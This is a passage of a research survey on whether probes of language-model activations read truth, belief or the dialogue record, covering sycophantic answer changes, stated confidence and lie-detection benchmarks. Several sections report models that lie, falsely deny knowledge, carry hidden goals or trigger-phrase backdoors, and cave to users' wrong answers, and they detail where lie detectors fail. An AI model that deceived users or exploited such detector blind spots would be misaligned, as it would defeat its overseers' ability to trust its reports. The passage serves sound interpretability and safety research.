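Training can evidently change a reading without any assertion in the context. For changes made by context alone, one hypothesis is that a reading reverses when the claims themselves, or claims that imply them, are asserted in the dialogue. The examples fit this hypothesis. A prompt that introduces Darwin contains no claim that the aether exists, or that implies it does, and the assistant asserts nothing by telling the stories. In the chakras conversation, the assistant does make assertions about chakras.

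A competing explanation is that the model keeps its own view of the facts when the pretence is explicit. "You are Charles Darwin" is an explicit request to pretend, like a request for a story, whereas in the chakras conversation the model slips into a role without being asked to. The biographical examples partly test this explanation, since they evoke a character without naming it or asking the model to pretend. If explicit pretence protected the readings, these examples should have moved them more than the system prompt did, but their protection gap was only about half as large as the system prompt's. This evidence is weak because the model adopted the character's identity only half the time.

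The hypothesis about the record also has problems. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not significantly change when they used the method of Slocum and colleagues, which places the statement in the assistant's turn. This makes the user's claim the assistant's own, so we might expect a reading that tracks the assistant's commitments to change. However, the cited appendix gives no figures for this check, and the main results compare groups of statements, so if asserting a statement raised every score equally, the increase would cancel out. The check still counts against the idea that the studies disagree only because they read different turns.

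More direct counterevidence comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words, to measure how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced. These terms surfaced much more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact, even while Qwen processed another model's answer that went along with the false fact.

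A false fact in the prompt registered like a true one only after the model had been trained on documents about roughly a thousand other facts. Even then, the model defended it less firmly than a model trained on that particular fact. The lens isn't a truth probe, and Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the Llama model, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. An assertion might reverse a reading along the truth direction while other parts of the activations still encode that the claim is false.

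The absurd facts are also hard for the hypothesis to explain. The prompts asserted them too, yet their readings were less likely to reverse. A simple list of what the prompt asserts would include absurd claims as readily as plausible ones, whereas a listener weighing testimony would be more likely to reject the absurd ones. Common ground could also exclude the absurd claims, if the model didn't go along with them. The prompts for implanted facts were also the most effective of 20 attempts at persuasion per fact. They gave reasons as well as assertions, while a prompt about Darwin gives no reasons to believe in the aether.

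The type of claim could matter too. Gemma made a fair number of mistakes about chakras even before the conversation, so its beliefs about them may have been easier to change than a larger model's knowledge of discarded physics. A better comparison would test one model on one set of claims, with and without an earlier assertion. The challenge test already includes an earlier assertion, because the model playing Darwin has just asserted the aether claim. The researchers recorded whether it backed down, but they took probe readings separately, on statements it had not asserted.

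## Does the probe follow the answer a model has already given?

A model's earlier answer might change a probe's truth reading even when nobody argues for that answer. Tran tested this with short quizzes in which a model answers a question, the user responds, and the model answers again. Tran trained a probe to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then froze it, so any later change in its score must come from the model's activations and not from retraining the probe.

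### Separating the objection from the answer

Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and got 81 of them wrong. Tran then kept the model's first answers fixed and varied only the user's next message. Tran splits that message into a speech act, which is what the user does, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, and a payload, which is an answer string that can be right, wrong or missing.

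| User's message | Answer supplied | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | none | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | none | 2 | 8 |
| Objects | none | 12 | 71 |
| States an answer | right | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states an answer | right | 65 | 15 |
| States an answer | wrong | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states an answer | wrong | 0 | 30 |

Asking the model again corrected none of the 200 answers, while objecting and stating the right answer corrected 65. Most of that effect comes from the text of the right answer, since stating it without an objection still corrected 57. The pattern held across twelve combinations of model and question set, where asking again corrected 0 to 11 of 200 answers and supplying the right answer corrected 48 to 116.

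Tran concludes that the model's answer depends on the string and hardly at all on the speech act. That fairly summarizes how errors get corrected, but it understates how much an objection affects right answers. After a bare objection, the model dropped 71 of its 119 right answers. It also dropped fewer right answers when shown a wrong answer with an objection than when shown a wrong answer alone.

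### Four signals on one transcript

Tran measured four quantities that researchers often treat as interchangeable measures of confidence:

- stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked;
- sequence likelihood, the typical probability the model assigned to each token of its answer;
- the frozen probe;
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false.

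Sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The frozen probe is a logistic regression on the last-layer activation, so its score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in each score from the first answer to the second on Qwen2.5-7B, with the change in accuracy for comparison.

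| User's message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.025 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

None of the signals changes in step with accuracy across the rows of the table. Stated confidence falls whatever the user says, even when accuracy rises by 25 points. Likelihood rises, which Tran attributes to the model repeating itself fluently. P(True) barely changes on average unless the user pushes a wrong answer.

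When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85, so on average the model gave its new answer at most about a 0.15 probability of being true. We would expect this if an assistant conceded that Australia's capital is Sydney while still representing it as Canberra. P(True) also ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well after the user's wrong suggestion (AUROC 0.86) as before it (0.85). But P(True) is the model's answer to a further question, so it doesn't directly measure an internal state.

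### Why the frozen probe isn't simply tracking truth

A truth probe's score should change only when the truth of the answer changes. The table compares this with what Tran's probe did.

| What happened to the answer | What a truth probe should do | Change in the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and kept when the user asked again | stay the same | +0.38 |
| Wrong, then corrected by the user | rise | +0.64 |
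| Right, then replaced by the user's wrong answer | fall | −0.35 |

The score's rise on errors that the model kept is the problem, because the question and the answer had not changed, and being asked again is no evidence that a wrong answer is right. Tran therefore calls the score a persistence readout, meaning that it tracks the answer the model keeps. Answer persistence is when a model keeps the answer it has already given, whether right or wrong.

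Persistence doesn't explain the whole table either. The model dropped its first answer in both of the last two rows, but the score rose in one and fell in the other, in line with the truth. The probe seems to partly track truth, with an added effect when the model repeats itself.

Another reason to distrust these figures is that Tran scored the probe on its own training questions, where it fitted the first answers almost perfectly. Wrong answers therefore started near 0, where scores can only go up, and right answers started near 1, where they can only go down. This nearly guaranteed the direction of every change in the table. The kept errors rose only to about 0.38, which is still on the "wrong" side. Their scores rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set, but this floor effect would produce much the same result.

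### Which models show the effect on new questions?

Tran later refitted the probe without the questions used to test it. The effect remained on Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe's score for errors the model kept rose by 0.32 when the user asked again. The score rose by 0.20 on Llama-3-8B and by 0.07 on Qwen2-7B, though the rise on Qwen2-7B could have been zero. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell by 0.10 when the user asked again and rose by 0.12 when the user agreed. It fell on Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The refitted probes still ranked the first answers reasonably well on every model, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.85, so a broken probe doesn't explain the failures.

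The effect was clear in one case, weaker in another, and didn't hold up on four models. Tran had registered two other hypotheses in advance, of which one failed and one was inconclusive, and found the persistence pattern by exploring the data afterwards.

On Qwen2.5-7B, we can rule out some simple explanations of the rise. The 81 kept errors account for the whole average change of +0.15 (81 × 0.38 / 200 ≈ 0.15), so the other answers hardly moved. Noisier activations on the second turn would have pulled all scores towards the middle, lowering right answers as well as raising wrong ones. Kept errors also rose by 0.40 when the model repeated itself word for word, so different wording isn't responsible. Changes in likelihood were only weakly related to changes in the probe score, which is evidence against fluency as the cause. However, right answers that started near 1 had no room to rise, so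 the probe might still score second answers higher in general, whether they are right or wrong.

Comparing the user's agreement with a request to answer again is more useful for separating belief from the dialogue record. When the user says "Yes, that's correct", the model gets testimony for its answer, and the answer enters the common ground. A probe of either belief or common ground should therefore rise more after agreement than after a request to answer again. On new questions, the rise on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.32 in both cases, and on Llama-3-8B it was smaller after agreement (0.12). A probe that tracked only the assistant's own commitments would show no difference, since the assistant has committed to its answer either way, and neither would a probe that just responded to repetition.

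All of this evidence is correlational. Tran did no steering, so nobody knows whether the state the probe detects helps cause the model to keep its answer.

### Does an earlier answer hold itself in place?

A model can repeat an answer because it gave that answer before, or because it works out the same answer each time. Tran's data show that most of the 81 errors are of the second kind. Asking only the original question in a fresh chat corrected none of them, so they can persist without an earlier answer or commitment in the chat. Stating the right answer at the third turn corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing.

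Researchers have to hide a model's earlier answer to find out whether it has an effect of its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final choice. In some runs the model's first answer stayed in the transcript, and in others "xx" replaced it. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and no advice was given, the model never changed it.

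Seeing its earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer, measured from token probabilities. With no advice, the model's confidence was about 0.21 higher than an ideal Bayesian observer's when the answer was visible, and almost the same as the observer's when it was hidden. The model's own earlier answer is not new evidence about a city's latitude, so it shouldn't make the model more confident. The increase is easier to explain if the model gives weight to an answer because it has already been stated.

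The model didn't blindly copy the earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues ran a control experiment with a very easy question, which of two numbers is even, and replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model rejected this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own correct answer. An earlier answer seems to influence the model most when it is unsure.

The length of the reply also affects how often a model corrects itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, close to the 15% (12 of 81) corrected after a bare objection in Tran's study. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, while the share of right answers it gave up rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. Tran's finding that models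 rarely correct errors after an objection may therefore apply mainly to brief replies, although reasoning helps with some multiple-choice questions in a way that it doesn't with trivia.

Lee also supplies some of the causal evidence that Tran's study lacks. When Qwen3-4B had no room to reason, adding a "keep the answer" direction to its activations cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero and the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model kept its answers whether or not they were right, which is the effect a persistence direction should have. But the effect was weak on Qwen3-8B, and on OLMo-2 7B it was no different from that of a random direction.

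### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

In a later study, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what a model's stated confidence predicts. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Only then did they learn that they had to choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". For each confidence measure, Kumaran computed

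gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

Stated confidence predicted the model's behavior better than it predicted whether the model was right, with an average gap of +0.16. For confidence based on token probabilities, the gap was close to zero.

A positive gap can appear even if stated confidence is simply belief. Suppose a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below 60%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, but how well it predicts correctness depends on how well the model knows the subject. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore contains something that guides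 the decision without tracking the truth. That could be what Kumaran calls commit-readiness, or it could be a badly calibrated belief, since a belief can guide action even when it is unrelated to the facts.

The same difference appeared in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. Right after the model answered, and before any mention of withholding the answer, a probe for its later decision about whether to withhold it had an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness had 0.66. The two probe directions were almost exactly at right angles. At the end of the question, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appears after the model answers.

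Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the component it shares with token-probability confidence. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of answers without steering. Steering along the part specific to token probabilities also changed the model's decisions about whether to withhold answers, so stated confidence isn't the only influence on them. On Gemma 3, the two original directions were too similar to separate.

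*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy more directly, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would output. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

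That is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A better test is to remove one signal and check whether the other remains. When Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its own.

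They also report that the two directions become opposed, with a cosine of −0.63, when a model rates its confidence and solves the problem in the same reply. They computed this figure from differences between average activations. Lee withdrew a similar measurement after getting cosines of 0.6 to 0.9 from shuffled labels, so the reversal also needs to be tested with shuffled labels.

Steering along the confidence direction changed the confidence that models stated. On mathematics problems, it lowered Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 23% or raised it to 99%, depending on the direction of steering. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points on Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the models have information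 about their accuracy but fail to report it.

This supports distinguishing what a model represents from what it says about itself. But the accuracy probe reads the end of the question, before there is an answer, so it could be detecting hard questions rather than whether an answer is true. A student can likewise know that she usually gets long division wrong without having a view on whether a particular answer is right.

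### Three senses of "commitment"

These studies use "commitment" differently from linguists. For Hamblin and his successors, it is a public obligation to stand by what one has asserted. In Kumaran's work, a model "commits" when it chooses to give an answer to a user instead of withdrawing it, so this sense is about keeping an answer. Other researchers say a model has committed when it has settled on an answer before writing it.

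Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define this last sense precisely. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would continue with one of a fixed set of phrases for each verdict. The model counts as committed from the point where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% to 12%, and never switches back. In the main experiments this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, on average, though the lead was shorter in a stricter replication.

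A model can settle early on a wrong answer, as this one did for eight verdicts on a task comparing two sums. Zhang and colleagues don't offer δ as a measure of belief, partly because it depends on which phrases they score. Steering could shift δ slightly but rarely changed the verdict.

| Sense of "commitment" | When it begins | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public obligation | when the model asserts the answer to someone | none of these studies tests it directly |
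| Having settled on an answer | before the model writes the answer | Zhang and colleagues |
| Keeping an answer | when the model repeats its answer or stands by it | Tran; Kumaran and colleagues; Lee; Kumaran |

Any of these can occur without the others. A model that makes the same mistake in a fresh chat keeps its answer without being obliged to. A model can settle on "yes" before it has told anyone. An assistant that says Sydney and then goes back to Canberra without comment was still publicly committed to Sydney, even though it didn't keep that answer.

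Tran's probe is relevant to whether a model keeps an answer it has given. Its scores would be consistent with tracking the assistant's public commitments, but they would fit repetition equally well, because Tran never varied whether the first answer was an assertion. The experiment with hidden answers comes closer to separating these explanations because it removes the model's earlier assertion from the transcript. But it also removes the text of the answer, so it can't show whether the model kept its choice because it had asserted it or because it could read the answer in the transcript.

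## Can probes catch a model asserting what it does not believe?

If an assistant tells a user that Australia's capital is Sydney while still representing it as Canberra, it has asserted something it doesn't believe. To catch this, a lie detector must compare what the assistant asserted with what it believes. The transcript is usually enough to establish what it asserted, so the probe is needed to determine what it believes.

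Suppose a probe gives b, the probability that the model believes the sentence it is asserting. The simplest detector reports

lie score = 1 − b

In the table, the assistant believes throughout that the capital is Canberra. The numbers are invented.

| What the assistant says | Lie score if the probe reads belief | Lie score if the probe reads the record |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Sydney", for the first time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
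| "It's Sydney", after the user has accepted the claim | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "Actually, it's Canberra" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A probe that tracks what has been asserted in the dialogue detects a lie only the first time the model tells it, and then flags an honest correction as a lie. A noisier probe might take several repetitions to switch, but it would still classify a falsehood as sincere once the model had repeated it often enough. The inverted readings in long conversations show that a probe can score an assistant's false claims higher than the truth.

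Many detectors use a single classifier trained on lies and honest answers instead of comparing two readings. The classifier's score can reflect any difference between the lies and the honest answers.

### The first claims about lying

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made an early case for lie detection in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argued that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text. For example, a false statement such as "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely than a true one to be followed by a sentence calling it an old misconception. They trained a small neural network on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, always testing it on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, accuracy was only 64%, or 71% with an adjusted cut-off.

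The labels in this study mark whether a sentence is true, not whether the model was lying. Azaria and Mitchell explain that a model can write a falsehood by accident because it produces one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few correct endings remain. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. A model might detect the error only after finishing the sentence, and a probe would then classify the sentence as false even though the model hadn't intended to say something false.

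Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original accuracies, then trained and tested the same kind of probe on the models' own answers to trivia questions. Average accuracy never rose above 59%. This is a poor result for filtering out a model's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence against lie detection, because the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, and the model may have no settled belief about those answers.

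Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why probes and outputs disagree. They compared the answers that GPT-2-XL and GPT-J gave with those that a linear probe preferred, and took the confidence of both into account. They sorted the disagreements into three classes:

- confabulation, where the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure;
- "deception", where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right;
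- heterogeneity, where the model and the probe do well on different questions.

Only the second class looks like concealed knowledge, and it was rare on two of the three question sets. It was more common on the third, CREAK, which contains true and false claims about well-known things, but so were confident errors by the probe. GPT-J's direct answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the probe. This near-chance accuracy may be due to the prompt, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better one would change the result. The probe had also been trained on many labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL similar training, its direct answers on CREAK were 4 points more accurate than the probe's.

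Later work has confirmed that models can hold knowledge they don't express. Servedio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gekhman and others that found this by probing. But failing to express a fact is different from lying about it, so researchers have increasingly tried to establish what a model believes before they test a detector.

### What Liars' Bench tests

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in November 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as containing 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models generated. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and takes the model's belief to be what the model consistently says when nothing is pushing it to lie.

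The table shows five of the seven settings. The other two involve insider trading and models trained to answer falsely after certain trigger phrases. The labelling rule for instructed deception comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The rest of the table, including the scores on Mistral Small 3.1, comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). The third column shows results for a linear probe trained on other lies, and the last column shows results for a probe trained on half of the setting's own examples.

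| Setting | What counts as a lie | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | a wrong answer, under instructions to deceive, to something the model otherwise gets right | not tested | not tested |
| Convincing game | claiming a property, such as being human, that contradicts what the model believes about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | denying knowledge of the user's gender, which training has given the model | 0.56 | 1.00 |
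| Harm-pressure choice | choosing a wrong answer about weapons or hacking when the request looks harmful | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | denying knowledge of a hazardous answer that the model has shown it knows | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The benchmark's own tests gave similar results. The main probe was trained on identical statements made under honest and dishonest instructions, and another used the model's state at the word "No" after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" Probes trained on the instruction pairs were near chance on most settings at a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the main probe's AUROC on denied knowledge was 0.12. A language model reading the transcript was the strongest detector overall, but it couldn't detect these denials either, since nothing in the transcript shows what the model knows.

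Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a model represents knowledge it falsely denies having in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. Al Zami and colleagues found that the wording of the replies might explain this more simply. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this setting deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A probe that treats "I do not know" as a sign of honesty would therefore rank most of the lies as more honest than the truthful replies. Flagging every denial as a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The layer also matters. A probe trained in the same way scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, but even at layer 40 it flagged none of the lies at the 1% cut-off.

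### Did the models believe otherwise?

The scores mean little if the models weren't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows the statement is false in the context where it makes it. Liars' Bench checks what the model believes in a different context, without the pressure. So if a conversation had changed what a model believed, the benchmark would label its sincere answer a lie.

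Cooney and colleagues also compared Llama 3.3 70B's harm-pressure choices with another model's judgement. The second model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A label can still be correct when the official answer is wrong, because a lie depends on what the model believes rather than on what is true. But some questions have several defensible answers, and a model that switches between them may not be lying.

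Another doubt is that models trained to lie may have learned to give false answers by reflex, without holding a contrary belief. Cooney and colleagues tested this by giving "gender secret" models tasks where the user's gender matters only indirectly, such as choosing word endings in a French translation. The Liars' Bench model trained to treat the user as male did so 49% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own models, which reason in writing before they answer, used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

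They then tested detectors on these and other models with hidden behaviours. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction or under pressure | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
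| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning stated the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the underlying circularity. Proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can detect.

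### Identical words, different beliefs

The most useful comparison keeps the assertion the same and varies only what the model believes. A detector that responds only to the words, or to the commitment they create, would score at chance. Al Zami and colleagues collected Llama's replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

To find a direction for knowledge, they wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same scripted denial, and took

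v = mean activation (answerable) − mean activation (unanswerable)

On the 190 replies, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793. Chance is harder to define here than usual because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a direction could separate them by topic alone. The usual range for random directions went up to 0.733. The knowledge direction also scored above the random range on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

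These results are modest evidence that activations contain information about belief that the assertion doesn't. The direction might still be detecting the kind of question. It might also detect that a model knows an answer when the model doesn't recognise that it does, in which case the model would be mistaken about itself when it denied knowing. This is a real possibility for Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked it about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, it said it had them on about a fifth of the questions.

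Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much stronger results with more training data and a more complex probe. They distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the transcript, from introspective ones, which contradict only what the model believes. A detector could catch contextual falsehoods just by comparing a reply with the rest of the transcript. Nearly all of the 163,016 training transcripts were labelled on that basis, so the probe might have learned nothing about belief.

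In part of the training data, though, the user follows a true or false answer with a question like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies honestly or dishonestly. An honest reply stands by a true answer and retracts a false one, while a dishonest reply does the opposite. This makes it harder for a probe to use agreement with the earlier answer as a shortcut, because agreement doesn't reveal whether a reply is honest.

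The probe also worked on models' false statements about themselves. Two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Both models asserted the same thing, so the record of what they said can't explain the result.

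Differences between the two models could explain this result, but probes also distinguished a single model's real hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The probes may still have detected only that the real goal was familiar from training. Even so, this result, which came from the same kind of hidden-goal test that Cooney and colleagues used, contradicts the impression they left that probes fail on trained lies.

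### Errors, concessions and agreed parts

An assistant can say that the capital is Sydney for reasons other than lying. The table shows what two accurate readings would be in each case.

| Case | What the assistant believes | What goes on the record | How test sets label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Canberra | the assistant is committed to Sydney | as a lie, though some labels are doubtful |
| Error | Sydney | the assistant is committed to Sydney | as false in truth datasets; Liars' Bench tries to exclude it |
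| Concession | Canberra if it only gave in, Sydney if the user persuaded it | both parties are committed to Sydney | often as a lie in either case |
| Agreed part | Canberra | Sydney is true in the performance, and the assistant doesn't vouch for it | as a lie in some datasets |

When a model asserts something false by mistake, its assertion matches its belief, so a lie detector should not flag it. A probe trained on Azaria and Mitchell's labels would flag it if the probe worked perfectly, because those labels mark whether a statement is true. Liars' Bench excludes most errors by requiring the model to give the right answer elsewhere, but this doesn't exclude a new mistake that the model happens to make under pressure.

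Concessions are harder to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues test belief partly by removing a pressure from the context and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If a researcher removed the user's insistence on Sydney, the assistant would say "Canberra", so its concession would count as a lie. But the user's insistence is also testimony that might have changed the assistant's mind, so the test can't distinguish conceding out of politeness from sincerely changing its view. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy labels have the same problem.

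Whether role play counts as lying depends on what the detector is for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant believes, reasoning that false content can harm users regardless of why the model produced it. That rule is sensible for a safety filter, but a user who asked for the role play hasn't been lied to, while one who doesn't know that a system prompt assigned the character might have been. Cooney and colleagues also include role play among their prompted lies, and they warn that a model may sincerely adopt the character's belief.

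On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the default assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the two sets of answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could tell them apart from the prompt alone. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and that of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

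Many of the probes seemed to track whether an answer obeyed the prompt. In one test, the researchers requested the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answers that followed instructions as more truthful. A new probe, trained partly on prompts that required wrong answers, reached 0.976 under the shared character prompts. It evidently wasn't tracking the character's opinions, but it could have been tracking either the assistant's beliefs or the truth, because the researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. Each conversation had only one question and one answer, so there were no earlier claims by the character that could have made its falsehoods look sincere.

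## Which experiments would tell the three readings apart?

A lie detector built on a truth probe works only as far as the probe's score depends on what the model believes, and not on what the speakers have put on record. One way to measure how much each contributes is to treat the score as a sum:

score = a + w·W + b·B + r·R

W is 1 if the proposition is true, B is 1 if the model believes it, and R is 1 if it is on the dialogue record; each is 0 otherwise. The constant a is the score of a proposition that is false, disbelieved and not on record, and the weights w, b and r are the amounts that truth, belief and being on record add to that score. A probe that measures only truth would have b = r = 0, one that measures only belief would have w = r = 0, and one that measures only the record would have w = b = 0.

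In ordinary test data, W, B and R are either all 1 or all 0, so true sentences score a + w + b + r and false ones score a. If true sentences average 0.9 and false ones average 0.1, then a is 0.1 and w, b and r add up to 0.8, but any way of dividing the 0.8 among them fits the data equally well.

To divide it, a researcher needs propositions for which the properties differ. Here is an invented example.

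| True (W) | Believed (B) | On record (R) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The combinations (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) differ only in R, so r = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Comparing (1,1,0) with (1,0,0) gives b = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and comparing (1,0,0) with (0,0,0) gives w = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The record accounts for more than half of the probe's range (0.5 of 0.8), even though the probe would look like a good truth probe on ordinary data.

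### Why all eight combinations matter

The sum assumes that each property adds the same amount whatever the others are. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to claims that are both believed and on record, and 0.1 to everything else. The four combinations above would then score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the same arithmetic would give r = 0.8 and b = w = 0. A pure record probe would produce the same values, but it would give 0.9 to a claim that is on record and disbelieved, while this probe would give that claim 0.1.

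The score can also depend on interactions, one for each pair of properties and one for all three together. With the constant and the three weights, that makes eight unknowns, so a researcher needs the average score for each of the eight combinations. The table shows how to produce each combination. Its last four scores are what the simple sum predicts in the invented example, and a different result would be evidence of an interaction.

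| W, B, R | How to produce it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | an obscure fact the model knows, stated and agreed | 0.9 |
| 0, 0, 0 | a falsehood the model rejects, never raised | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | an obscure fact the model knows, never raised | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | the right answer to a question the model gets wrong, never raised | 0.3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | the model's own wrong answer, never raised | 0.2 |
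| 0, 1, 1 | the model's own wrong answer, stated and agreed | 0.7 |
| 1, 0, 1 | the right answer to a question the model gets wrong, stated by someone it distrusts and accepted for the sake of the conversation | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 1 | a falsehood the model rejects, conceded in a debate with assigned sides | 0.6 |

Claims that are on record but that the model disbelieves are the hardest to produce, because stating a claim can make the model believe it. The experiments should use obscure facts, because famous ones are already on record before anyone speaks. A claim that nobody has raised differs from one that both speakers have denied, so denied claims should have their own label.

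A researcher could use the commitment stores from Robinson and colleagues' debates to code R. R could also take intermediate values. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, for example, define common ground as a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly the speakers mutually hold a belief.

It is safer to fit the sum to the probe's raw score than to the probability computed from it, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the log odds by 0.41, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 raises them by 2.5. An effect of constant size on one scale can look like an interaction on the other, so the researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

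### Measuring belief without the probe

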